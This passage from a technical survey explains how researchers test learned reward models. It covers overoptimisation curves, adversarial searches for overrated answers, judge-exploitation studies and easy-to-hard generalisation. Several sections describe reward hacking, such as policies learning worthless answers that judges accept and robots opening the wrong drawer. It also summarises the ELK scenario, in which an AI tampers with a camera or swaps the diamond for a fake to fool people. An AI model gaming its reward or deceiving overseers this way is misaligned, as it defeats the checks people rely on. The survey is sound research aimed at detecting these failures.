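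To avoid choosing a lucky N, they used half of the prompts to pick the limit and the other half to measure its effect. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit gained 9.2 points on the six combinations with the worst top-ranked answers and 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of noise, because a second run with a different random seed may peak at a different point. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies and evaluated them every ten steps. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the judged comparisons, and they warn that these intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

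A small error in locating the peak loses little of the gain. By Gao's best-of-N formula, stopping at half the peak's KL loses 9% of the gain, and going to twice the KL loses 17%. At four times the KL, the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve is flatter, losing 5% and 8% at the same half and double points, and the gain reaches zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

Guessing where a curve will turn beyond the tested range is much riskier. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives correct answers a higher average score but wrong answers a wider spread. With few samples the higher average wins. With many, the top score more often comes from the group with the wider spread. For normally distributed scores with means $\mu_c, \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c, \sigma_w$,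 the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$N^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs | $N^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 |

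These three reward models have nearly the same held-out accuracy, yet one fails almost immediately and another would pass any test that is practical to run. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how many of the answers are correct, but it shows that small differences in spread can move the turning point a lot.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao's team confirmed that a reward model trained on more comparisons withstands more optimisation, but found no clean formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

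They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed policy and paired them off, producing 300,000 comparisons for the gold model to label. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test the reward models, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each reward model reached.

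This peak gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Exponential tilting gave almost the same results. Noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, also gave almost the same results, but with slightly looser fits.

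The experiment clearly shows steeply diminishing returns, but it doesn't determine the exact formula. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, where its fit did not differ significantly from that of the other formula. The difference was significant for the two larger models with clean labels. Over this range the two formulas have nearly the same shape. If $M$ rose another hundredfold, to 30 million, plain $\log M$ would predict a further gain equal to 74% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the other formula would predict 59%.

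Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gain from a simplified model:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\big(K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}.$$

$\Delta$ is the average true reward gained over the starting policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among answers, and $K$ is the KL budget in nats. $p$ is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for the current prompt. It roughly measures how much comparisons on one prompt help with another.

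The part with $K$ applies to any reward model, even a perfect one. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimising over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16 this bound is $1.92\sigma$, and a perfect reward model gains $1.77\sigma$.

The part with $M$ comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are candidates for a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer in this model, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of these candidates. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean. (The extra 1 allows for falling back on an average answer.)

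Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The next table uses $p = 0.01$.

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL (nats) | Equivalent N | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 165 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 1,600 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,000 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 163,000 | 4.7σ |

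Ten times as much data allows 2.3 more nats, so N can be ten times larger, but this raises the ceiling by only about half a standard deviation.

This table can't set a developer's budget, because nobody can measure $p$ directly and a ceiling doesn't show what a real reward model will achieve. Aouad's team proves that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1 + 2pM)$. For 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that is 2.0 nats instead of 8.7. The theory therefore leaves the useful budget somewhere between best-of-20 and best-of-16,000.

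The general shape is more useful than the constants. A developer can train reward models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, run the optimisation test on each, and see how the peak moves. The experiment supports extrapolating from this trend only within limits. It increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. It also used no human labels or reinforcement learning.

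### False alarms and false passes

Gleave's team criticised this whole approach, which they call the rollout method, when they proposed EPIC. A policy can turn out badly despite a correct reward because training failed, or turn out well despite a wrong one.

The learned reward curve helps identify the false alarms. If the learned reward barely rose, the optimiser failed and the test shows little about the reward model. If it rose a lot and the true reward didn't rise with it, the reward model is at fault. Training a control policy on the true reward with the same settings helps confirm the diagnosis, since bad settings should spoil that run too. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it doesn't train a policy.

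A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores is an ambiguous case. Razin and colleagues proved that such a model trains a policy very slowly, which is a defect for someone who plans to train with it.

False passes are harder to handle. In Gleave's example, a learned reward that swaps the user's second and third choices causes no regret until the first choice becomes unavailable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar case in a small gridworld. After the researchers added a second goal, a learned reward gave clearly different values from the true one, yet policies trained on either reward earned almost identical returns. The paper also describes a changed environment in which the learned reward would lead to a true return of zero.

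The early part of the curve can expose such a swap. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0 to the user, the learned reward exchanges the values of B and C, and the starting policy produces all three equally often. Its average true reward is then 6. Best-of-2 sampling raises this to 6.4 when selecting by the learned reward and to 8.2 when selecting by the true one. By N = 20, both averages are close to 10. The tester should therefore also plot the true reward obtained by optimising the true reward itself, and compare the two curves at low KL as well as at the end.

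Another remedy is to remove the best options. With a pool of scored answers, the tester can delete the answers selected for each prompt and run the selection again, which in the example would put C ahead of B. In a simulator, the tester can block the usual route and retrain. Unlike a direct comparison such as EPIC, this covers only the changes the tester thinks of.

Every new policy in these tests should also be trained from scratch. McKinney and colleagues call for more evaluations of this kind because a learned reward may work only for the policy trained alongside it.

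### Shared faults and stronger optimisers

A gold model can have the same blind spots as the reward model under test, and then both curves rise while real quality falls. The experiment by Raychev and colleagues shows how hard this is to exclude. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on Reddit votes to judge stories. They used it to label the training data for smaller judges from the same model family, then used those judges to train the policies. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

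According to the gold model, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. But the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge. When the researchers showed a different judge 80 pairs of stories from two of these comparisons, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 (52.5%). Distinguishing that rate from 50% would take about 1,500 pairs. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.

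*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that using several gold models helps only with errors they don't share. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. A gold model from another family, as in Aouad's experiment, is somewhat safer. It is better still to have people judge a sample of answers from the start, the peak and the end of the curve. Shared errors usually make the reward model look better than it is, so a fall in the gold reward is stronger evidence than a rise.

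A reward model can also pass the test because the optimiser was too weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards for several simulated tasks and then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. The new policies did well. In the blood glucose control task, however, true performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, a decline that a test of the original length would have missed.

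The evidence on larger policies is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. In Raychev's study with reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended. These findings may be compatible, since one is measured in KL and the other in steps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also notes that testing two sizes can't rule out a threshold above which exploitation suddenly gets worse. Gao's team expected that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that can.

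A tester can respond by using an optimiser at least as strong as the intended one, running it well past the planned stopping point, and repeating the test whenever the policy changes. Even so, passing the test is evidence only about the amount and kind of optimisation applied.

### A collapse that the learned score barely showed

Watching for a suspicious climb in the learned reward can miss failures. In the textbook case the learned reward climbs while the true reward falls, but *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) reports failures without such a climb. The paper studies a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what a policy's actions will lead to and how much reward they will earn. The model's predicted return plays the same part here as a learned reward.

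For each of two simulated robot tasks, running and walking, the researchers ranked 45 policies by real return and by the return the world model predicted. The two rankings agreed closely, with Kendall correlations of 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking. The researchers then froze the model and trained ten policies per task against it for 500 more steps. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for running and 29 for walking, while predicted returns fell by only 5 and 17. One running policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9.

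Audits with two or four real episodes detected none of the failures on either task. With eight episodes, they detected 67% of the failures in running and none in walking. These percentages rest on very few cases, because the model apparently misordered the old and new versions of only three running policies and two walking policies. The 67% would therefore be two out of three.

Part of the problem was that the audit's confidence intervals were very wide, because they hold for any distribution of returns within known limits and for every comparison at once. By the same formula, comparing just two policies with eight audits at 95% confidence leaves a margin of 1.27 times the largest error the audit allows for. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of that error would take about 2,400 audits. Starting both policies from the same initial state didn't help, because their trajectories soon diverged.

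An ordinary comparison of averages gives a weaker guarantee but needs far fewer labels. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 63 independent answers at each of two steps are enough to detect a drop of 0.5 four times out of five. Detecting a drop of 0.2 as reliably takes about 390 at each step.

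## Searching for outputs the reward model overrates

Ordinary sampling rarely produces the outputs that strong optimisation will reach, just as random rollouts almost never reached the false peak of the Mirage reward. Testers therefore also search for these outputs deliberately. They can edit existing answers and check whether the score changes as it should, have a program search for bad answers with high scores, or train a policy briefly and inspect what it produces.

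### Edits that should and should not change the score

An invariance test changes something irrelevant to quality, such as wording, length or format, and the score should stay about the same. A sensitivity test damages the answer, for example by adding a false step, and the score should fall. The tester knows how each edit affects quality, so nobody has to rate the edited answers from scratch. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to the comparisons in RewardBench, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that even minor edits cause large drops in accuracy. Some edits, such as turning text into speech and back, can garble the meaning, so a few of the drops may be legitimate.

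In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) set four criteria for process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The score should ignore style, fall when the logic breaks, and stay low when someone adds text to a flawed solution that was chosen to inflate its score. Training a policy on the score should also produce more correct answers. To test the criteria for style and logic, the researchers edited solutions to mathematics problems and recorded the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

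| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen reward model (7B) | Skywork reward model (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Neither model was sensitive to style, but Skywork's scores hardly changed when a solution made an unfounded assumption, and neither model reliably lowered its score when a solution belonged to another question. (The paper's text says that Skywork detects these mismatched solutions and Qwen mostly doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.) Some drops may be small because the solution already contained an error, so its score had little room to fall. Damaging only solutions that started with a high score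 would avoid this.

Edits can only test for faults that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that nobody had anticipated. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task. The comparison was simple, but OpenAI made it only after users and employees had complained.

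Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model read sampled answers with their scores and propose features that the reward model might favour. Other language models then edit answers to add each feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but a trusted judge usually prefers the version without it.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. On some topics it gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. Adding invented details about fictitious events raised its score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time. Effects varied a lot by topic. For example, formatting an answer as a list added 2.3 points for how-to questions and almost nothing on a broad mix of prompts. The results also depend on the judge, because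 its preferences determine what counts as a fault. One reported bias is toward suggesting professional support to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which is arguably good advice.

### Automated search for bad answers with high scores

A search can also look for any overrated answer, without starting from a particular feature. It tests whether such answers exist and measures how much effort it takes to find one. If the reward is a program, the search can be quite mechanical. For example, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) runs outputs through a faulty checker and a strict one and logs where they disagree.

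In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They compared it with other search methods on the same target and 128 prompts. A serious fault here is an answer that the target scores above average even though its gold reward is about two standard deviations below average.

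| Searcher | Found a wrongly ranked pair | Found a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 19% | 0% |
| Ordinary policy training, three times longer than was best | 8% | 1% |
| Language model trained to find faults | 100% | 100% |

A tester who had tried only synonyms and new styles would have reported no serious faults, even though the reward model had a serious fault for every prompt.

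The trained searcher also worked on three leading reward models. Human judges checked 50 of its finds per model and confirmed between 79% and 100% of them. For one of these models, people confirmed 83% of the finds but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, so a weak judge can make a successful search look like a failure. One model overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, and another overrated answers without punctuation. The models seldom overrated the same answers, so a clean result for one is little evidence that another is sound. This kind of search will also miss any fault that the target shares with the second reward model.

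Tiwari's team searched for short strings that raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. On eight solutions not used in the search, the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The team concludes that Qwen resists this optimisation entirely.

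### A short training run

Tiwari and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. With Qwen as the reward model, the learned reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, which promised to solve the problem step by step. Qwen checks for wrong steps, and this answer contained none. The earlier search could not have found this answer because it only added text to flawed solutions.

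With the small Skywork model, the learned reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. To see what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

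of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but with accuracy so low it can't have come mainly from correct solutions.

The high scores for wrong answers are stronger evidence against the reward models than the flat accuracy is. The policy could barely solve any AIME problems to begin with, and the paper reports no control run on the true reward, so accuracy might have stayed flat even with the true reward.

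Rephrasing changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, but it lowered the scores of the trained policy's solutions by 0.17. The two reward models differ in size, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is still a good reason to repeat invariance tests on optimised outputs.

### The wrong drawer

A fault can also grow while true performance improves. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against an instruction. They recorded how often the robot succeeded and how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

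| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's own completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer watching only the success rate would have been pleased. Held-out accuracy gave no warning either. A random success outscored a random failure 85.0% of the time (this figure is the AUROC), but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer cases made up about 17% of the starting policy's failures, so

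$$0.850 \approx 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914.$$

The robot made little progress in most of the other failures, and these were easy to recognise. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the total would still have been 0.76.

Exponential tilting, which gives each output a weight of $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, explains why both outcomes grew. If $p_c$ is the share of outcome $c$, then at the start of optimisation

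$$\frac{d \log p_c}{d\lambda} = \bar r_c - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average learned reward and $\bar r$ is the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. An outcome doesn't have to outscore success to spread. It only has to outscore whatever it replaces.

This allows a check without any training, by running the starting policy once, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the correct one. Luo's team predicted that Robometer would encourage this error in one of three placements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that placement and disappeared in the other two. The check's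 predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the team made seven of them before training. However, all nine studies involve the same two tasks, and the check covers only faults that the tester can name and the starting policy already produces.

The drawer result also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with policies trained on Robometer, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the completion signal.

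Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives to reward models' training data. These are bad outputs that closely resemble good ones, in this case the same action applied to another object in the scene. They also want evaluations to report how a reward model scores such failures relative to the policy's other outputs. For written proofs, the equivalent test would compare a sound proof with a copy containing one false step, which is much harder than comparing it with gibberish. The paper doesn't retrain Robometer on hard negatives, but it shows that training on a separate classifier, built from labelled outcomes, raised success without raising wrong-drawer failures.

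### Is a found fault within reach?

The search by Bukharin's team found a serious fault for every prompt, but ordinary training found one for only 1% of prompts, even when it ran far too long. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also warn that a policy may never learn the biases they found. A fault's importance depends on how often the policy produces it as well as how highly the reward model scores it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often a fault appears by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of answers per training step. The result, which they call exposure, is the number of faulty answers the judge accepts per step. If 4% of 256 answers show a fault and the judge accepts 61% of those, the exposure is about 6.2. They fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer, then trained it on mathematics with language models as judges.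 The policy came to exploit a fault in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first fault it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that fault in only six. No fault with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within 300 steps in the main runs. But exposure at the start predicts only the first fault. In three further runs with two planted faults, the one with the lower exposure (0.9 to 1.5) had replaced the other by step 300, because the judge accepted it more often.

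Without planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers were of these kinds. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded about eight such answers in a whole run, whereas each fault the policy came to exploit in the main runs had first been rewarded at least 234 times. The judges did have these faults, but this policy was very unlikely to exploit them in a run of that length.

Accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. Huang and colleagues had also found the more accurate judge more prone to exploitation in their own training runs.

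Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. Because the training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem, it reinforced an accepted fake about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. Exposure to exploitation should therefore be measured on the hardest prompts planned for training.

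Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of the rule, in which the change in a trait's average level at each step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. A trait that no output shows therefore can't grow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly predicts how a behaviour will change, based on how common it is at the start and how much more reward than average it earns. These calculations can miss habits that spread from other prompts. For example, OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to answers with the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without that personality.

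Exposure predicts which fault comes first better than it predicts when that fault will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to cheat in half its answers. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median takeover step for eight unseen set-ups of a larger model. Its error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

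If a fault is too rare to show up in a sample, its frequency has to come from extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this from the probabilities that a model assigns to the behaviour on a small set of queries, though the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A KL limit offers less protection than one might hope. If a fault starts at frequency $p$ and ends at $q$, then

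$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \mathrm{KL}.$$

A one-in-a-million fault can therefore reach at most about 10% of answers at 1 nat, but 41% at 5 nats.

### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no overrated outputs, the reward model may still have faults that a different method or a larger budget might find. The Qwen reward model passed a search and then failed completely in training. To estimate how reliably a searcher finds faults, the tester can plant known faults in a copy of the reward model and count how many the searcher finds. Finding ten out of ten would give a 95% lower confidence bound of $0.05^{1/10} \approx 74\%$ on the searcher's success rate, but only for faults like the planted ones.

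Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran a test of this kind on the step that proposes features. The step worked best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the planted feature, and worse when nearly all or almost none did. The weakness on rare features matters because ordinary sampling already misses rare faults. Later rounds of the search can produce features that no sample contained. For example, the triple spaces came from repeated variations on a single typing error.

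### Retraining on the faults

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the answers their search found to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with the original one. Adding more of these answers made the final policy worse, perhaps because they were too similar. The procedure took three times the usual computation. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also retrain on discovered failures, using the reward model itself to guide the search.

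The longer stable training is good evidence that retraining helped. The failed search is weaker evidence, because the reward model had been trained on output from the same searcher.

Blocking individual faults can achieve very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer. In two runs they blocked the kind the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same fault as in the original run. In the other two they blocked the fault the policy had exploited first, and it exploited another one 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. These policies had 14 planted faults, so a substitute was always available, but an ordinary policy may not have one.

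Luo's team had more success by removing the reason for the high score. Before scoring each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place in the simulator and rendered the images again, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most damage, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. This repair needs a simulator, which few language tasks have. For language tasks without one, a tester can check a retrained reward model with a different searcher and another short training run.

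## Whether a pass on easy tasks says anything about hard ones

All the checks described so far need answers that can be graded. Exam questions, code with tests and forecasts that resolve within a week usually have such answers, but unsolved problems and ten-year plans almost never do. Because tasks get into a test by being easy to check, they are not a fair sample of the tasks on which developers will use the reward model.

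Uneven samples are sometimes easy to correct. If hard prompts make up 5% of the test and 50% of real use, the tester can give each one ten times its normal weight. But reweighting requires some hard prompts with known answers, and it can't make up for a kind of task the test leaves out.

### Being right and looking right

Suppose the labels come from a checker who judges 99% of easy answers correctly but only 60% of hard ones. One possible reward function gives a point to every correct answer, and another gives a point to every answer the checker would accept. The next table compares the two when half of the policy's easy answers and a fifth of its hard answers are correct, and best-of-N breaks ties at random.

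| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the two rewards agree | 99% | 60% |
| Correct after best-of-16, reward for being right | 100% | 97% |
| Correct after best-of-16, reward for looking right | 99% | 27% |

On easy tasks, the two rewards are practically interchangeable. On hard tasks, only 20% of the policy's answers are correct. The checker accepts 60% of the correct answers (12% of all answers) and 40% of the wrong ones (32% of all answers), so only 12 in 44 accepted answers, or 27%, are correct. That is little better than using no selection, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

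An easy test can even favour the wrong reward, because the checker that labelled the training data usually labels the test too. If the checker is right on 99% of easy answers, a reward for looking right to the checker matches every label, while a reward for being right matches only 99% of them. On a test of 500 answers, the reward for being right would get a perfect score less than 1% of the time.

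If the labels were always correct, a tester would need about 300 easy answers for a 95% chance of seeing the two rewards disagree at least once. Six hard answers would be enough, but nobody has labels for hard answers.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this argument with a story about a vault. An AI system operates a building full of sensors and locks to protect a diamond. It has learned to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses sequences whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of those would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. An obvious remedy is to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple scenes, where people are sure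 of the answer, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" translates the prediction model's information about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every simple scene, but after a sophisticated theft the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

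The three researchers' argument shows that an easy test can't rule out the human simulator, but not how likely training is to produce it. They find it plausible that easy questions would be enough, but they want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method that could conceivably fail.

Ruling out a human simulator by design has also proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the prediction model's internal state, since a human simulator would tend to ignore that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary but are no more honest.

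### The case for easy supervision

The best reason for optimism is that a reward model usually starts from a pretrained model. A language model trained on a lot of mathematics may already represent whether a step follows from the previous one. If so, training on easy examples only has to connect the score to that representation, which should apply to hard problems too. The human simulator has to learn a particular checker's mistakes, and easy data contains few of them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory of this kind for reward models, based on observations that pretrained networks use separate groups of neurons for individual tasks.

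Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the idea on question answering. They gave language models either easy or hard examples, tested them on hard questions, and measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}.$$

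With ten or fewer examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain in accuracy on hard questions that hard examples produced, across four datasets and six human measures of difficulty. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling errors, for instance 20% against 10%. Easy examples recovered less of the gain when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, the share recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples (ages 13 to 14) to 57% with third-grade ones (ages 8 to 9).

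A model can recover a high share and still get many answers wrong. If an untrained model gets 50% of hard questions right, a model trained on hard examples gets 60%, and a model trained on easy examples gets 58%, the share recovered is 80%, but the model trained on easy examples still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that their hard questions had reliable labels and that the models might have seen some of the answers during pretraining. They trained models to answer questions, not to score answers, though one of their methods comes close to a reward model because it scores each answer option with a linear function of the network's internal state and picks the highest.

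Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

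$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

In one study, researchers sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels grew, and across large gaps it sometimes made models perform worse than they did without it.

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Hase's main results come from a model without instruction training, while Kordi's team used models that already had it, so easy examples had less latent ability left to draw out. The two teams also define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between human ratings and difficulty for language models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

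### Reward models trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. They expected reward models to transfer better than policies do, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one.

Their results from selecting among answers support this. They weighted each sampled solution's vote by its score, which improved on simple majority voting more for hard problems than for easy ones. With 1,024 samples, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five difficulty levels, with human supervision only on easy problems. They also trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to pick the best of 16 samples. With this selection, the policy fully solved about 32 of 300 interview-level problems,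 compared with 10 for a single sample. On 100 competition problems, the count rose from 0 to 3.

The reinforcement learning results are weaker. The next table gives the percentage of problems that 7-billion-parameter policies solved in two series of runs. The reward model learned from steps labelled by people in one series and by a program in the other.

| Training | Easy, human labels | Hard, human labels | Easy, program labels | Hard, program labels |
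|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Repeated DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 42.0 | 12.2 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Repeated DPO on all problems, with the reward model | – | – | 49.6 | 10.7 |

Nearly all the improvement is on easy problems. The averages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so going from 12.2% to 14.9% means solving 39 of them instead of 32. PPO with only an answer key for easy problems already solved 37, so the reward model and the hard problems together added two, as they did in the other series. When repeated DPO trained on all problems instead of only easy ones, with only the reward model to score the hard ones, it solved 28 hard problems, down from 42. A drop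 of that size is close to what chance could produce, but it doesn't support the idea that the reward model was a good guide on those problems.

Sun and colleagues also used answers to some hard problems when they chose the best checkpoint of each run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. A developer who had no answers to hard problems couldn't have chosen checkpoints this way.

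### When the labels are weak everywhere

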